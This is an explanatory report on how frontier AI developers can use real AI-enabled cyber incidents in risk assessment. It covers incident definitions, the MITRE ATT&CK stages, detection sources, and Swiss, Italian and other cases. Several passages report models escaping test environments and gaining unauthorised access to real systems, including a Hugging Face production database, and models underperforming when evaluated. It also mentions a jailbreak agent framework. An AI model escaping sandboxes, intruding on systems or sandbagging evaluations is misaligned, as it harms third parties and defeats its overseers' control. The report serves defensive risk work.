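# Using real-world AI-enabled cyber incidents in frontier model risk assessment

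## What counts as an AI-enabled cyber incident, and what a risk assessment asks

An AI-enabled cyber incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to unauthorised access, disruption, theft or fraud involving real computer systems. The contribution can range from one phishing email to most of a break-in. An ordinary attack on an AI company, such as the theft of its source code, does not count unless an AI system helped to carry it out. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, study these incidents because they have to judge, before release and for as long as people use a model, how much damage it could do or help others do. Laboratory tests provide some of the evidence for that judgement. Real attacks provide further evidence, though it usually arrives later and is messier.

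In a misuse incident, a person uses an AI model to attack someone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks, gives the example of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. Its operators used a commercial developer's models to automate 80–90% of the effort of an intrusion and stepped in only at critical decision points.

In a model-initiated incident, the model takes an unauthorised action that no person asked for. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's Claude models reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

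A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, either because someone stopped it or by chance. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a case in which models made use of misconfigured sandboxes (isolated test environments) but compromised no system outside them. Misuse can also produce near misses, such as when a provider closes a criminal's account before the malware has run anywhere.

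Other bodies draw these lines differently. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, ties the word "incident" to harm that has happened. OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event that leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Near misses are hazards in that vocabulary. So, perhaps, are some real intrusions: if a model gets into a company's database, reads it and breaks nothing, that is an AI-enabled cyber incident under the definition above, while under the OECD's wording it depends on whether the reading harmed property or breached a protected right. Anyone who compares incident counts from two sources has to check this first. (The legal definitions in California and the EU differ again.)

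### The attack chain and the technique catalogue

An attack chain is the sequence of stages in a cyberattack, from reconnaissance to final damage. Security analysts mostly describe these stages with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. It suits incident work because it is "grounded in real-world observations" (MITRE, 2026).

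A tactic in the catalogue is the attacker's goal at a given moment, or, as MITRE puts it, the "why" of a technique. The catalogue lists fifteen tactics for attacks on organisations' networks, and the following invented example includes them all. A gang wants to steal a company's customer records and then lock its machines. It gathers information about the company (reconnaissance) and sets up servers and accounts to work from (resource development). It gets into the network when an employee opens an infected attachment (initial access) and runs its malicious code there (execution). It makes sure it can return after a restart or a password change (persistence) and obtains an administrator's rights (privilege escalation). Meanwhile, it tries to make its activity look normal (stealth) and breaks the tools defenders would use to detect it (defense impairment). It steals names and passwords (credential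 access), works out how the network is laid out (discovery), moves from machine to machine (lateral movement) and gathers the customer records (collection). It controls the captured machines from outside (command and control), copies the records out (exfiltration) and locks the machines by encrypting their data (impact). Real attackers skip stages, repeat them and run several at once, so the order is only a rough guide.

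Each tactic has techniques, which are ways of reaching the goal, and narrower sub-techniques. In an example from the public wiki page *MITRE ATT&CK*, initial access is a tactic, phishing (T1566) is a technique for achieving it, and a phishing email sent to a chosen victim with an attachment (T1566.001) is a sub-technique. A procedure is what a particular group did with a particular tool.

Version 20 of the catalogue, released in October 2026, lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for organisations' networks (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). It added techniques that AI makes possible and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Older sources list fourteen tactics because MITRE split "defense evasion" into stealth and defense impairment only in April 2026 (MITRE's April release notes, also titled *Updates*, 2026). An analyst comparing incidents coded before and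 after the split has to recode one set.

The numbering gives incident investigators and test designers shared labels for what attackers do. If investigators record that a model carried out lateral movement in a real attack, an evaluation team can check whether any of its tests cover lateral movement. At Anthropic, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) coded real attackers' use of AI this way in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. Their results challenge the practice of judging how dangerous attackers are by their technical sophistication or the number of techniques they use.

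### What a risk assessment contains

In a frontier model risk assessment, a developer works out whether a model's risk of severe harm is low enough to release it or keep offering it. For cyber risk, the assessment begins with a harm scenario. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, recommends that each scenario specify the attacker, the weaknesses exploited, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. Scenarios are based partly on past disasters such as NotPetya, the destructive malware of 2017. The developer then uses bottleneck analysis to find the stages that are hardest for attackers, because AI help would make the most difference there. If a gang can already write a convincing email but cannot find its way around a large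 network, a model that writes better emails adds little to the danger.

Pre-deployment evaluations test a model's dangerous abilities and behaviour before release. Sets of questions about security are the cheapest. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In a cyber range, it has to complete many steps in sequence on a simulated network. Human experts also probe the model directly, and controlled trials measure uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with the model than without it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often test a model before adding any safeguards to find its maximum ability, again after adding them to see what they block, and once more as close to release as possible.

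The developer compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it has committed to add safeguards or hold back the model. Training compute would be easier to measure, but it is only loosely related to danger, and nobody can yet measure risk itself reliably. The thresholds in force in January 2026 mostly concerned two abilities: giving people with little expertise significant help with sophisticated attacks, and carrying out an attack from start to finish without a human. Amazon's threshold concerned a "moderately skilled actor" who could find and exploit valuable new vulnerabilities with the model's help, whereas OpenAI's "High" level covered models that remove existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations.

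The Forum concedes that nobody has settled what "significant" uplift means in these thresholds, or what combination of evidence shows that a model has crossed one. Two careful developers could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same scores. The Forum also notes that the frameworks generally set no threshold for help to highly skilled, well-resourced groups, though such groups may be able to do the most harm.

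Safeguards are measures meant to keep people from misusing a model's abilities. Some change the model itself, for example by training it to refuse certain requests. Others are applied outside the model, such as filtering and monitoring its inputs and outputs or limiting access to vetted users.

The fullest public procedure for deciding whether to release a model is the European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how a provider can show that it meets the EU AI Act. The provider identifies the risks, analyses each one, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and determines whether the result is acceptable. If it is not, the provider adds safeguards and repeats the process. The provider may go ahead only if the result is acceptable, and must otherwise withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. The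 judgement must include a safety margin, partly because a test may not reveal everything the model can do.

Under the code, providers consider serious incidents and near misses when they list the risks, and historical incident data when they analyse them. They also have to reassess their whole framework if incidents or near misses suggest that the risks from one of their models are unacceptable. That duty covers incidents "involving their models or similar models", so an incident involving one company's model can require another company to reassess its framework.

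### Capability, propensity and use

A risk assessment has to cover a model's capability (what it can do), its propensity (what it tends to do) and its use (what people do with it). Evidence about one of these is often poor evidence about the others. For example, a model may be able to break into a server but never try unless someone asks. Criminals may also have no interest in using a model that would readily help them.

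Samwald and colleagues also ask providers to examine "affordances", roughly the tools and access that let a model act. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains propensity with the example of a model's tendency to hallucinate.

Misuse incidents are mainly evidence of who attacks, whom they attack, and at which stages they use AI. They also give a lower bound on capability, since a model that did a step of a real intrusion can do that step, at least with that operator's help. They don't show the most a model can do, because attackers may not have asked for more.

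Model-initiated incidents are the main real-world evidence on propensity, since no person asked for the action. How much they reveal depends on the set-up. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test and into the production database of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident* quotes OpenAI as saying that the models had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". Their behaviour is therefore good evidence of what such models can do to a live system, but uncertain evidence about the version that customers get. The Anthropic cases depended partly on access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. A working barrier would have prevented the intrusions, and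 the models' propensity would have gone unseen.

A near miss provides evidence about the same things as the completed event would have. It also provides evidence about the safeguards if someone finds out why no harm followed. For example, Anthropic now runs a classifier, an automatic filter, that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment before the action runs, and then alerts a human. An attempt that the classifier blocks counts in its favour, but an attempt that fails because the model guessed a wrong password does not.

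### Why tests alone leave a gap

Most cyber evaluations measure capability, which is only one part of risk. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, base this argument on standard risk analysis, which identifies a hazard, then estimates how often it will occur and how bad the consequences will be. A benchmark covers a hazard and one factor in its frequency, namely how reliably the model performs the task. The rest of the frequency depends on whether attackers adopt the tool, which depends on whether it cuts their costs, lets them hit many victims at once, needs little skill and gets past defences. The consequences depend on who adopts it, whether it enables new kinds of attack, and how many more people become able to attack.

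Phishing is the main example. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though language models can write fluent emails cheaply and ChatGPT had been available since November 2022. An industry monitoring group saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away domain names. If losing free domains hurt phishers that much, writing emails was probably not their main constraint, and tests of email quality were measuring the wrong thing.

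Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested three frontier models of the time (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 100 requests they wrote to resemble what a working attacker might type. The requests were phrased neutrally, such as asking how to search part of a Linux system for stored access keys. The models answered 90–99% of them, and got between a third and just over half right. On the openly malicious requests of HarmBench, an existing test set, the same models complied only 8–34% of the time, so a developer that relied on blatant prompts would have greatly overestimated how reliably its model refused harmful requests. Lukošiūtė and Swanda nevertheless rated the risk as moderate, because the help sped up known techniques for people who already had some skill and brought no great savings or scale. That rating is now out of date, because far stronger models have replaced all three. It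 was also incomplete, because their requests didn't cover initial access or lateral movement.

They consider the objection that, because nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become threatening, broad testing is worth having as an early warning, whatever attackers are doing today. They reply that effort is limited and someone has to set priorities. Events since then have strengthened the objection. Reviewing the evidence up to late 2025, Bengio and colleagues judge that AI has very likely contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfake fraud. Slow adoption in 2023 turned out to be a poor guide to later use. But this also supports the underlying point that adoption needs to be measured repeatedly, which no benchmark can do.

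Even as measures of capability, tests err in both directions. They overstate it when the answers were in the training data, or when a multiple-choice format lets a model take shortcuts. They can also overstate it by testing isolated skills. One AI system finished in the top 3% of a hacking competition for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one. Tests understate the danger when a model gets stuck on something a human partner could quickly fix, or when testers fail to draw out its full ability. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders have reportedly got more cyber capability out of some models than pre-deployment testing had found, by building better software around them. In experiments, models have also underperformed specifically when they were being evaluated. A developer therefore cannot correct its scores by raising or lowering them all by a standard amount.

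The same report states that no one had reported a fully autonomous end-to-end attack in the real world, but its evidence stops before December 2025. By the end of July 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed real intrusions that their own models carried out without anyone ordering them. Incident evidence goes out of date quickly. It also rarely shows that AI caused a trend, because attacks may rise for unrelated reasons or seem to rise because detection has improved. Tests do not share this second weakness.

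### From incident to decision

Handling an incident takes eight steps: find, verify, classify, investigate, test, estimate, decide and report. Someone has to notice the event, perhaps in provider telemetry (the AI company's records of model use) or in a victim's logs. Analysts then verify that AI was involved and establish how much of the attack it carried out. They classify the event by stage, technique and harm so that others can compare it with past cases. Investigators look for the cause, which in a model-initiated incident includes the developer's own test set-up. Evaluators turn what the model did into a test and run it on newer models. Risk analysts revise their estimates of how likely and severe the harm scenario is. The developer decides whether to release, restrict or withdraw the model, or to strengthen its safeguards, and reports to the authorities and others who need to know.

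In practice the steps overlap, and a legal report can be due while the investigation is still open. Providers have to keep the relevant records before an incident occurs. Samwald and colleagues warn that information about the lead-up to a serious incident is often scattered, and may be lost or overwritten by the time the provider learns of the incident.

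## Finding incidents: who sees them and what each source misses

When an attacker uses an AI model to break into a company, the evidence ends up in at least two places. The AI provider has the prompts and the model's replies, while the victim has the logs of its own machines. Neither can normally see the other's records, and often only one of them knows that anything has happened. Much of the public evidence comes from providers. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies as evidence of AI use in real attacks during 2025.

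### AI companies

Provider telemetry includes prompts, replies, account data and tool calls, which are the model's requests to run a command or use another program. A case usually begins when an automatic filter flags a conversation or someone outside sends a tip. An analyst then reads the account's history, looks for linked accounts and bans them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe some of these cases in threat reports. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, spent about ten days mapping the campaign and published its account in November, about two months after first noticing the activity.

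A model provider's records show what the AI did more directly than any other source, but they show much less about what happened next. If a user copies code the model wrote and runs it elsewhere, the provider sees the code but not the break-in. The provider sees more when the model works as an agent, because the output of each command comes back to the model. Attackers can also split a job across accounts or providers so that each piece looks harmless on its own. Some business customers have contracts under which the provider keeps no prompts.

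Filters probably catch careless attackers more often than careful ones, and the company then chooses which cases to publish. (Uneven detection also affects the study by Guru and colleagues, whose sample was 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned.) A threat report can therefore show that a kind of attack happens, but it is a poor guide to how often. Publishing makes a company look vigilant but also reveals that its product helped a criminal, and it is hard to say which way these incentives bias the published cases.

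For a model-initiated incident during a test, the developer should hold the whole transcript. The weak point there is whether anyone reads it.

### Security firms

A security firm usually starts investigating after a victim has noticed something and hired it. Its investigators copy disks and memory, collect network logs and reconstruct the intrusion, which can take weeks or months. They can often date the break-in, identify the malware and list the stolen files. The client has a say in whether the firm publishes any of this. Small organisations that cannot afford such a firm rarely appear in its reports.

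Investigators cannot see the attacker's conversation with the model, so they must infer AI use from what the attack left behind. Some attacks leave more evidence than others. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, Frontier Model Forum director Meserole (2026) describes malware that, while running, called general-purpose models to write malicious functions on demand. Such malware must contain instructions for the model and a way to reach it, both of which investigators can find, whereas a phishing email written by a model contains neither.

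Intrusions by AI agents are somewhere in between. Italy's national incident response team reported in November 2026 that agents had broken into a large number of systems within a few hours. According to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026), the Italian team found that each action looked like normal traffic on its own. Defenders have to combine several clues, such as the origin and frequency of requests, the volume of data transferred and the sequence of events. An organisation that keeps few logs will have trouble doing this, and will probably record an ordinary attack or none at all.

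### Victims and national cyber agencies

Victims know best what they lost, though they may take time to find out. The European Commission detected an AI-assisted attack in October 2026. *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 24 November that the attack had exposed the names and email addresses of users of EU Academy, the Commission's training website.

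A national agency hears from many victims and can compare their cases. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre announced the country's first confirmed attacks with AI agents on 24 November 2026. Its notice, *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, gave no number but said that every attack the agency knew of had succeeded. Its director, Florian Schütz, gave the first count two days later in a broadcast interview, saying that four of five attacks had succeeded. Three of the five had targeted operators of critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water or telecoms suppliers, and two of those had succeeded. There were no major outages.

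The counts kept changing. On 2 December, Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026) reported that ten institutions in four sectors had been attacked, three of them successfully. Six of the ten were cantonal (state-level) authorities. By 7 December the agency had twelve reports, according to Inside IT's *KI-Agenten attackieren kritische Schweizer Infrastruktur* (2026).

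The total doubled in less than a week while the number of successes fell from four to three, and none of these accounts explains the drop. One guess is that the scope changed. The five November cases included small and medium-sized companies that had come forward voluntarily, whereas Inside IT describes the twelve reports as attacks on critical infrastructure. If the agency left the smaller companies out of the December figures, the three successes could be two earlier ones and one new one. Constantin (2026), in *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, had already noticed that "every attack" in the notice became four out of five in the interview, without explanation.

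The share of successful attacks fell from 100%, the figure in the headline of Inside IT's *Cyberangriffe mit KI* (2026), to 80% and then 30% in eight days. This doesn't establish a trend, because the first cases to reach an agency tend to be successes. Victims are more likely to notice a break-in than a failed attempt, and they have more reason to report it.

At least one of the twelve reports should not count as an AI-enabled cyber incident, because the access was authorised. It concerned a successful attack in the postal sector under a bug bounty programme, in which an organisation pays researchers to find its flaws. Outsiders can seldom make such corrections because the agency treats reports as confidential and publishes information about incidents only if this helps to protect others or the victims consent.

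One Swiss victim, the Università della Svizzera italiana (USI) in Lugano, has identified itself. In its first notice, summarised on 19 November in Corriere del Ticino's *L'USI vittima di un «incidente informatico»* (2026), the university said that intruders had accessed data between 9 and 17 November through a flaw in online form software. The summary does not mention AI. The next day, in Corriere del Ticino's *L'attacco hacker all'USI?* (2026), the university's operations director, Alan Valnegri, blamed AI agents. Anyone searching the news on 19 November for AI-enabled attacks would have missed the case.

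Valnegri also said the university noticed the attack because it had disrupted the form system and left traces there. An intruder who caused less disruption might have stayed longer. According to Netzwoche, he took the logs as a sign of an automated attack because the intruder had opened all the files at the same time. That is decent evidence of automation, but it doesn't show that AI was involved, since an ordinary script can also open many files at once.

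### Databases built from news

The best-known public totals come from the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) report in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* that it had approximately 2,700 records in 2024, 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. The daily averages for those periods are about 7, 13 and 19 records.

These are counts of news events about AI harms of every kind. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same occurrence into an "event" and tags it by topic. The monitor takes the events tagged with AI, and a small language model discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual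 articles, and the monitor uses the majority label. Another model writes the title, summary and details from three of the articles, and helps to merge events that look alike. The process runs daily on events one to four days old, which makes the monitor fast, but the OECD doesn't independently verify the claims in the articles.

Cyberattacks are a small part of these reports. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts them into fourteen themes, of which cyberattacks are one, with child safety, privacy and health among the others. The totals also include hazards, where no harm has occurred. Even a record about cyberattacks may not describe an actual attack. OECD's *Tech Giants Warn of Surge in AI-Driven Cyberattacks, Urge Global Cyber Defense* (2026) records an open letter from more than 100 companies. OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks and Data Breaches Highlight Security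 Gaps* (2026) is based on a survey by the security firm Bitdefender, in which 59.2% of respondents reported AI-driven social engineering (tricking people into giving access or money) within a year. People can rarely tell whether a model wrote the message that fooled them, so that figure may mostly measure respondents' beliefs about whether AI was used.

Nor does the growth in records show that incidents grew at the same rate. Qiao and colleagues warn that media coverage, reporting biases and changes in collection methods all affect the totals. The OECD replaced its classification method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older records since, so a comparison of 2024 with 2025 depends partly on that work. And the monitor misses whatever journalists miss. OECD's *AI Incidents* itself calls the cases in the media and academic publications likely "only a small subset". (Correcting a count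 for the missing cases is a statistical problem of its own.)

The AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs, relies more on people. Anyone can submit a link to a published report, and editors decide whether to accept it. They group all reports of one event under a single incident number, which limits duplicates. Coverage depends on what people submit and how much time the editors have. The database covers AI harms in general. Narrower lists, such as hackingincidents.ai, a public ledger of AI-enabled attacks, still miss any attack that nobody has reported publicly.

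### Sharing among developers

If a criminal loses an account at one AI company and opens one at another, neither company may understand the activity until they share what they have seen. The Frontier Model Forum runs a private channel for this. According to Meserole, all six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and concerning capabilities. Many developers also have voluntary channels to the US government.

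A case enters the Forum's channel when a member decides to share it. That can happen long before anyone publishes the case, but the agreement is voluntary and outsiders cannot check how fast sharing happens. Companies also face legal uncertainty. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law lets them tell each other, and on when information they volunteer to a government agency could become public.

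He also recommends that such channels carry a few meaningful signals instead of a large volume of reports. This is sensible for defenders, who have limited time, but it removes the routine cases needed to count how common AI-enabled attacks are. The membership is also limited, since it includes no Chinese developer. Governments haven't filled the gap so far. Qiao and colleagues examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

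### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. If an attacker runs the model on private hardware, the developer receives no prompts, so it has no telemetry to search and no account to ban. If the attacker rents the model from a hosting company, that company may have logs, but it may not have a team looking for misuse.

The tools named in the Swiss and Italian warnings make it harder to identify the model behind an attack. The Swiss agency reported that attackers had used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs in which AI agents look for weaknesses, choose tools, check the results and plan the next step. It gave ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI as examples of agents that anyone can reach online, but didn't link either to a Swiss case. The Italian bulletin added others, including DeepSeek Harness, an open-source agent with a built-in prompt that gets past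 the underlying model's safety limits. These frameworks are software around a model, so knowing which one an attacker used doesn't establish which model it used or where that model was running. The Swiss agency also reported that the number of such agents available online had almost doubled since October, but this is a count of tools, and many attackers or none may use a given tool.

Provider reports will therefore over-represent models that people can use only through a company's own service. The absence of an open-weight model from those reports is very weak evidence that criminals don't use it. A fall in bans could mean that safeguards deterred attackers or that attackers moved to a private copy of another model.

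Meserole expects the problem to grow through adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. The new model gains abilities from the stronger model but not its safeguards, and anyone can misuse it once its makers release it openly. Several of the Forum's members sell access to closed models, so they have an interest in this argument, but the mechanism is still plausible.

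The remaining evidence comes from the victim's side. The Swiss agency gives operators of critical infrastructure technical indicators for spotting attacks that use these tools. Such indicators can work wherever the model is running, as long as the attacker doesn't change the tool too much.

### Several reports of one operation

In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft each published an account of the same five state-linked groups that had used OpenAI's models, so adding up the two accounts would give ten groups. Duplicates are harder to spot when sources use different names for the same group. Microsoft calls one of the five Forest Blizzard, while MITRE's technique catalogue lists it as APT28. Providers and agencies also tend to leave out victims' names, which would be the easiest way to notice an overlap.

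News databases can record the same incident twice when coverage continues for more than a few days. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. Coverage of the USI attack began on 19 November and was still appearing on 2 December, so it could easily have produced two records. The opposite error is just as possible, because the 2 December article covered attacks on ten institutions and a system that counts news events could store it as one record. Since a total can contain both errors, a fixed discount won't correct it.

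To avoid counting an incident twice, an analyst can first choose a unit and use it for every case. GTG-1002, for example, can be counted as one operation or as about thirty targets. The analyst can then compare dates, type of victim, entry point and attack software across reports. If several of these match, the reports belong in one record with several sources. If only one or two match, it is safer to keep separate records and mark them as possible duplicates.

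### A minimum incident record

The OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents has 29 criteria and is meant to work across countries and sectors. A record for cyber incidents alone can be shorter, but it has to cover the model, the attacker's access to it and the stages of the attack. Here are the fields such a record needs, with the public facts from Switzerland up to 7 December 2026.

| Field | Cases reported to the Swiss agency | The attack on USI |
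|---|---|---|
| Unit of count | Five attacks (26 November); ten institutions (2 December); twelve reports (7 December) | One victim; links to other attacks not public |
| Dates | First reports shortly before 24 November; dates of the attacks not public | Access between 9 and 17 November; public notice by 19 November; AI blamed on 20 November |
| Victim | Of the ten: six cantonal authorities, two financial companies, one IT service provider, one educational institution; names not public | University in Lugano |
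| Kind of incident | Of the ten: three misuse incidents, seven near misses | Misuse incident |
| Attacker | Unknown | Unknown |
| Attack software | "Agentic offensive frameworks"; products not public | Not public |
| Model and version | Not public | Not public |
| Access to the model (provider's service, hosting company or private copy) | Not public | Not public |
| Entry point | Weak passwords and known flaws, as a general description; details of each case not public | Flaw in online form software; product not public |
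| Stages and techniques | Not public case by case | Initial access, probably T1190 (exploiting a public-facing application); collection; exfiltration |
| Autonomy level | Not public | Not public |
| Harm | No major outages as of 26 November; other harm not public | Form answers and attached documents exposed; about 8,000 people warned |
| How it came to light | Not public | Disruption and traces in the form system |
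| Evidence that AI took part | Not public | Director's statement; logs showing all files opened at once |
| Sources and possible duplicates | Agency's notice and later statements; one of the twelve reports was a paid test | University's notice and director's interviews; may be the educational institution in the agency's count |
| Status | Open; reports still arriving | Forensic work unfinished on 20 November |

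Such a record should distinguish between information that is unknown and information that is known but not public. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers, and Valnegri expects the trail from USI to end at servers in places that guarantee anonymity. The agency, however, presumably has some evidence of AI use in its cases that is not public, and it could share this with a developer in confidence. Each entry also needs a date, because a record that stated only "four of five successful" would have been out of date within a week.

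The fields for the model and the access to it are empty in both columns, and a developer needs these most. No AI company can tell from the public facts whether its model was used. To find out, someone would have to combine the agency's evidence with a provider's logs. The agency could give the provider the times of the intrusions and the commands the agents ran, and the provider could search its tool calls for them. A match would identify the model. If nothing matched, the attacker might have used another company's model or a private copy of an open-weight one, or the provider might have deleted the logs.

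## Establishing what the AI did in an attack

An analyst examining a suspected case has to establish whether the attacker used AI and, if so, whether the AI made a difference to the attack. A gang that asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in its ransom note has used AI, but it would have locked the same machines anyway, so a developer can learn almost nothing from the case about how dangerous its model is.

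Knowing that an attacker used AI is becoming less informative. ITPro quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group (the company's team for tracking attackers), as saying that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". He may be overgeneralising, but if he is even roughly right, finding AI in another attack is no surprise, and most of the work is establishing which model the attacker used, which stages it carried out and what the attacker gained.

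### Evidence that the attacker used AI

Provider telemetry is the strongest evidence because it identifies the model and usually preserves an agent's commands in order. However, outsiders have to rely on the provider's account of it. The telemetry also may not show whether the access was authorised, since a criminal and a hired tester may type much the same things.

Prompts and agent instructions that investigators recover from a machine come next. The security news site CyberInsider describes a Google case from the second quarter of 2026, in which a criminal took over an organisation's cloud infrastructure and combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and ready-made agent instructions. In less than six hours, the criminal built and launched a large operation to steal credentials. A prompt is good evidence of what the attacker wanted from the model, but it doesn't show what the model did unless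 the replies or logs also survive. Malware that calls a model while it runs belongs at about the same level.

Investigators can also find evidence on an attacker's own server. Researchers at the security firm Cisco Talos followed a compromised machine's traffic to a download server that a Chinese-speaking crime group had left open to the public. According to CyberInsider, it held malware, scripts, tools and a list of roughly 170,000 web addresses to target. Such finds establish what the attacker had and perhaps what the attacker planned, but they are weaker evidence of what happened to any particular victim. The target list, for example, does not show which of those sites the group broke into.

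The next-best evidence is the attacker's behaviour in the victim's logs. Speed alone proves little, because ordinary scripts are fast too. Adaptation is better evidence. A simple script that meets an unexpected error repeats the step or stops, whereas an agent reads the error and tries something else. A human intruder does this too, but if the changes come within seconds and on several tasks at once, an agent becomes the more likely explanation.

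The weakest technical evidence is code that merely looks machine-written. VPNCentral's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage* reports that in March 2026 Microsoft inferred AI help from emoji markers and chatty comments in the code of a group it calls Coral Sleet. Two months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) reported an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, which it believed criminals had developed with AI. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning that the software's makers didn't know about it. The signs of AI included "educational docstrings", explanatory notes like those in a textbook's sample code. The OECD news monitor entry *Google Thwarts First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Attempt* (2026) treats these signs as confirmation that AI was used.

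Code that looks AI-written doesn't establish that the attacker used AI. Programmers of every kind now write code with AI, so an attacker may have copied a tool that somebody else made with a model. Attackers can also delete comments that suggest a model wrote the code, so clean code is no evidence of human authorship. Even if a model did write the code, its style can't establish who or what ran it.

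### The hackingincidents.ai ledger

Evidence grades, which label how well AI's part in an incident is established, make this kind of ranking usable across many cases. The security writer Daniel Miessler uses three such grades in *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public ledger of attacks since January 2023 that he announced in a newsletter (Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*). The ledger had 289 cases, with data to 17 November 2026.

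| Grade | What earns it | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The AI provider, the victim, a government or the primary investigator states that the attacker used AI, with evidence such as telemetry, recovered prompts, forensic detail or malware that calls a model | 146 |
| Strong | A credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces such as model-written code or comments | 110 |
| Suspected | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand, from one secondary source or the attacker's own claim | 33 |

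A case can be graded "confirmed" without anyone outside having checked the statement. Of the 289 cases, only 57 have two or more independent publishers, 201 have one, and 31 are known only through an incident database. Even if all 57 were graded confirmed, 89 of the 146 confirmed cases would still lack a second independent publisher.

The attack on the Università della Svizzera italiana became public just after the ledger's data cutoff, and it is a useful test of how the ledger's grades are worded. The university said that AI agents were responsible. That statement and the university's logs could arguably earn the grade "confirmed", although the logs are evidence only of automation. Analysts should therefore always check the evidence behind a grade.

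The ledger also records autonomy levels, meaning how much of an attack the AI carried out without a person's direction. In 25 cases the AI ran the attack on its own, in 67 it was semi-autonomous, and in 197 it assisted a human. The evidence grades don't cover these labels, so a case could have telemetry proving that a criminal used a model but only one sentence in a press release to support the claim that the model ran unattended.

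Language model developers can't use the ledger's total of 289 cases as it stands. All five entries for 2023 involve faked voices or faces, such as a cloned voice in a fake kidnapping. These have little bearing on whether a model can break into a server. Only 119 cases include the name of a model. The total also varies between sources, with 289 cases on the ledger's front page and 286 in Miessler's newsletter of 18 November, and he expects he has missed some attacks and got others wrong. The entries are published reports, so their steep yearly growth partly reflects what people noticed and wrote up.

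Risk assessors would do better to grade three claims separately: whether the attacker used AI, how much the AI did alone, and whether it changed the outcome. The same case can easily have strong evidence for the first claim and almost none for the last.

### What the attacker would have achieved without the model

To judge the uplift in a real attack, the analyst needs to compare what the attacker achieved with the model to what the same attacker would have achieved without it. The analyst can't observe this counterfactual and has to estimate it.

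"Without the model" can mean that the attacker has no AI at all or that the attacker has the next best model available. A government that wants to know how much harm AI causes should use the first comparison, while a developer deciding whether to restrict its own model should use the second, because attackers would probably switch to another model. An entry in the OECD's monitor describes an attacker who found that Western AI services refused offensive tasks and used DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to run autonomous attacks. If one of the Western services had helped, its uplift over DeepSeek might have been small even if its uplift over working without AI was large.

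Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* that Sandra Joyce, who heads Google's threat intelligence work, sees attackers using AI for scale, speed and sophistication. Sophistication is easier to study as two separate gains, which are that attackers need less skill and that a larger share of their attempts succeed.

| Possible gain | Comparison that could show it | How it can mislead |
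|---|---|---|
| Speed | Time between stages, set against similar intrusions without AI | Scripts are fast too, and missing logs can make an attack look shorter than it was |
| Scale | Victims per week, set against the same group's earlier campaigns | The group may have recruited people or bought better tools |
| Skill | Whether the operator could repair the model's mistakes or finish a stage when it failed | Experts also ask a model simple questions to save time |
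| Success | Share of similar targets that the attacker breached with and without the model | Failed attempts often go unnoticed |

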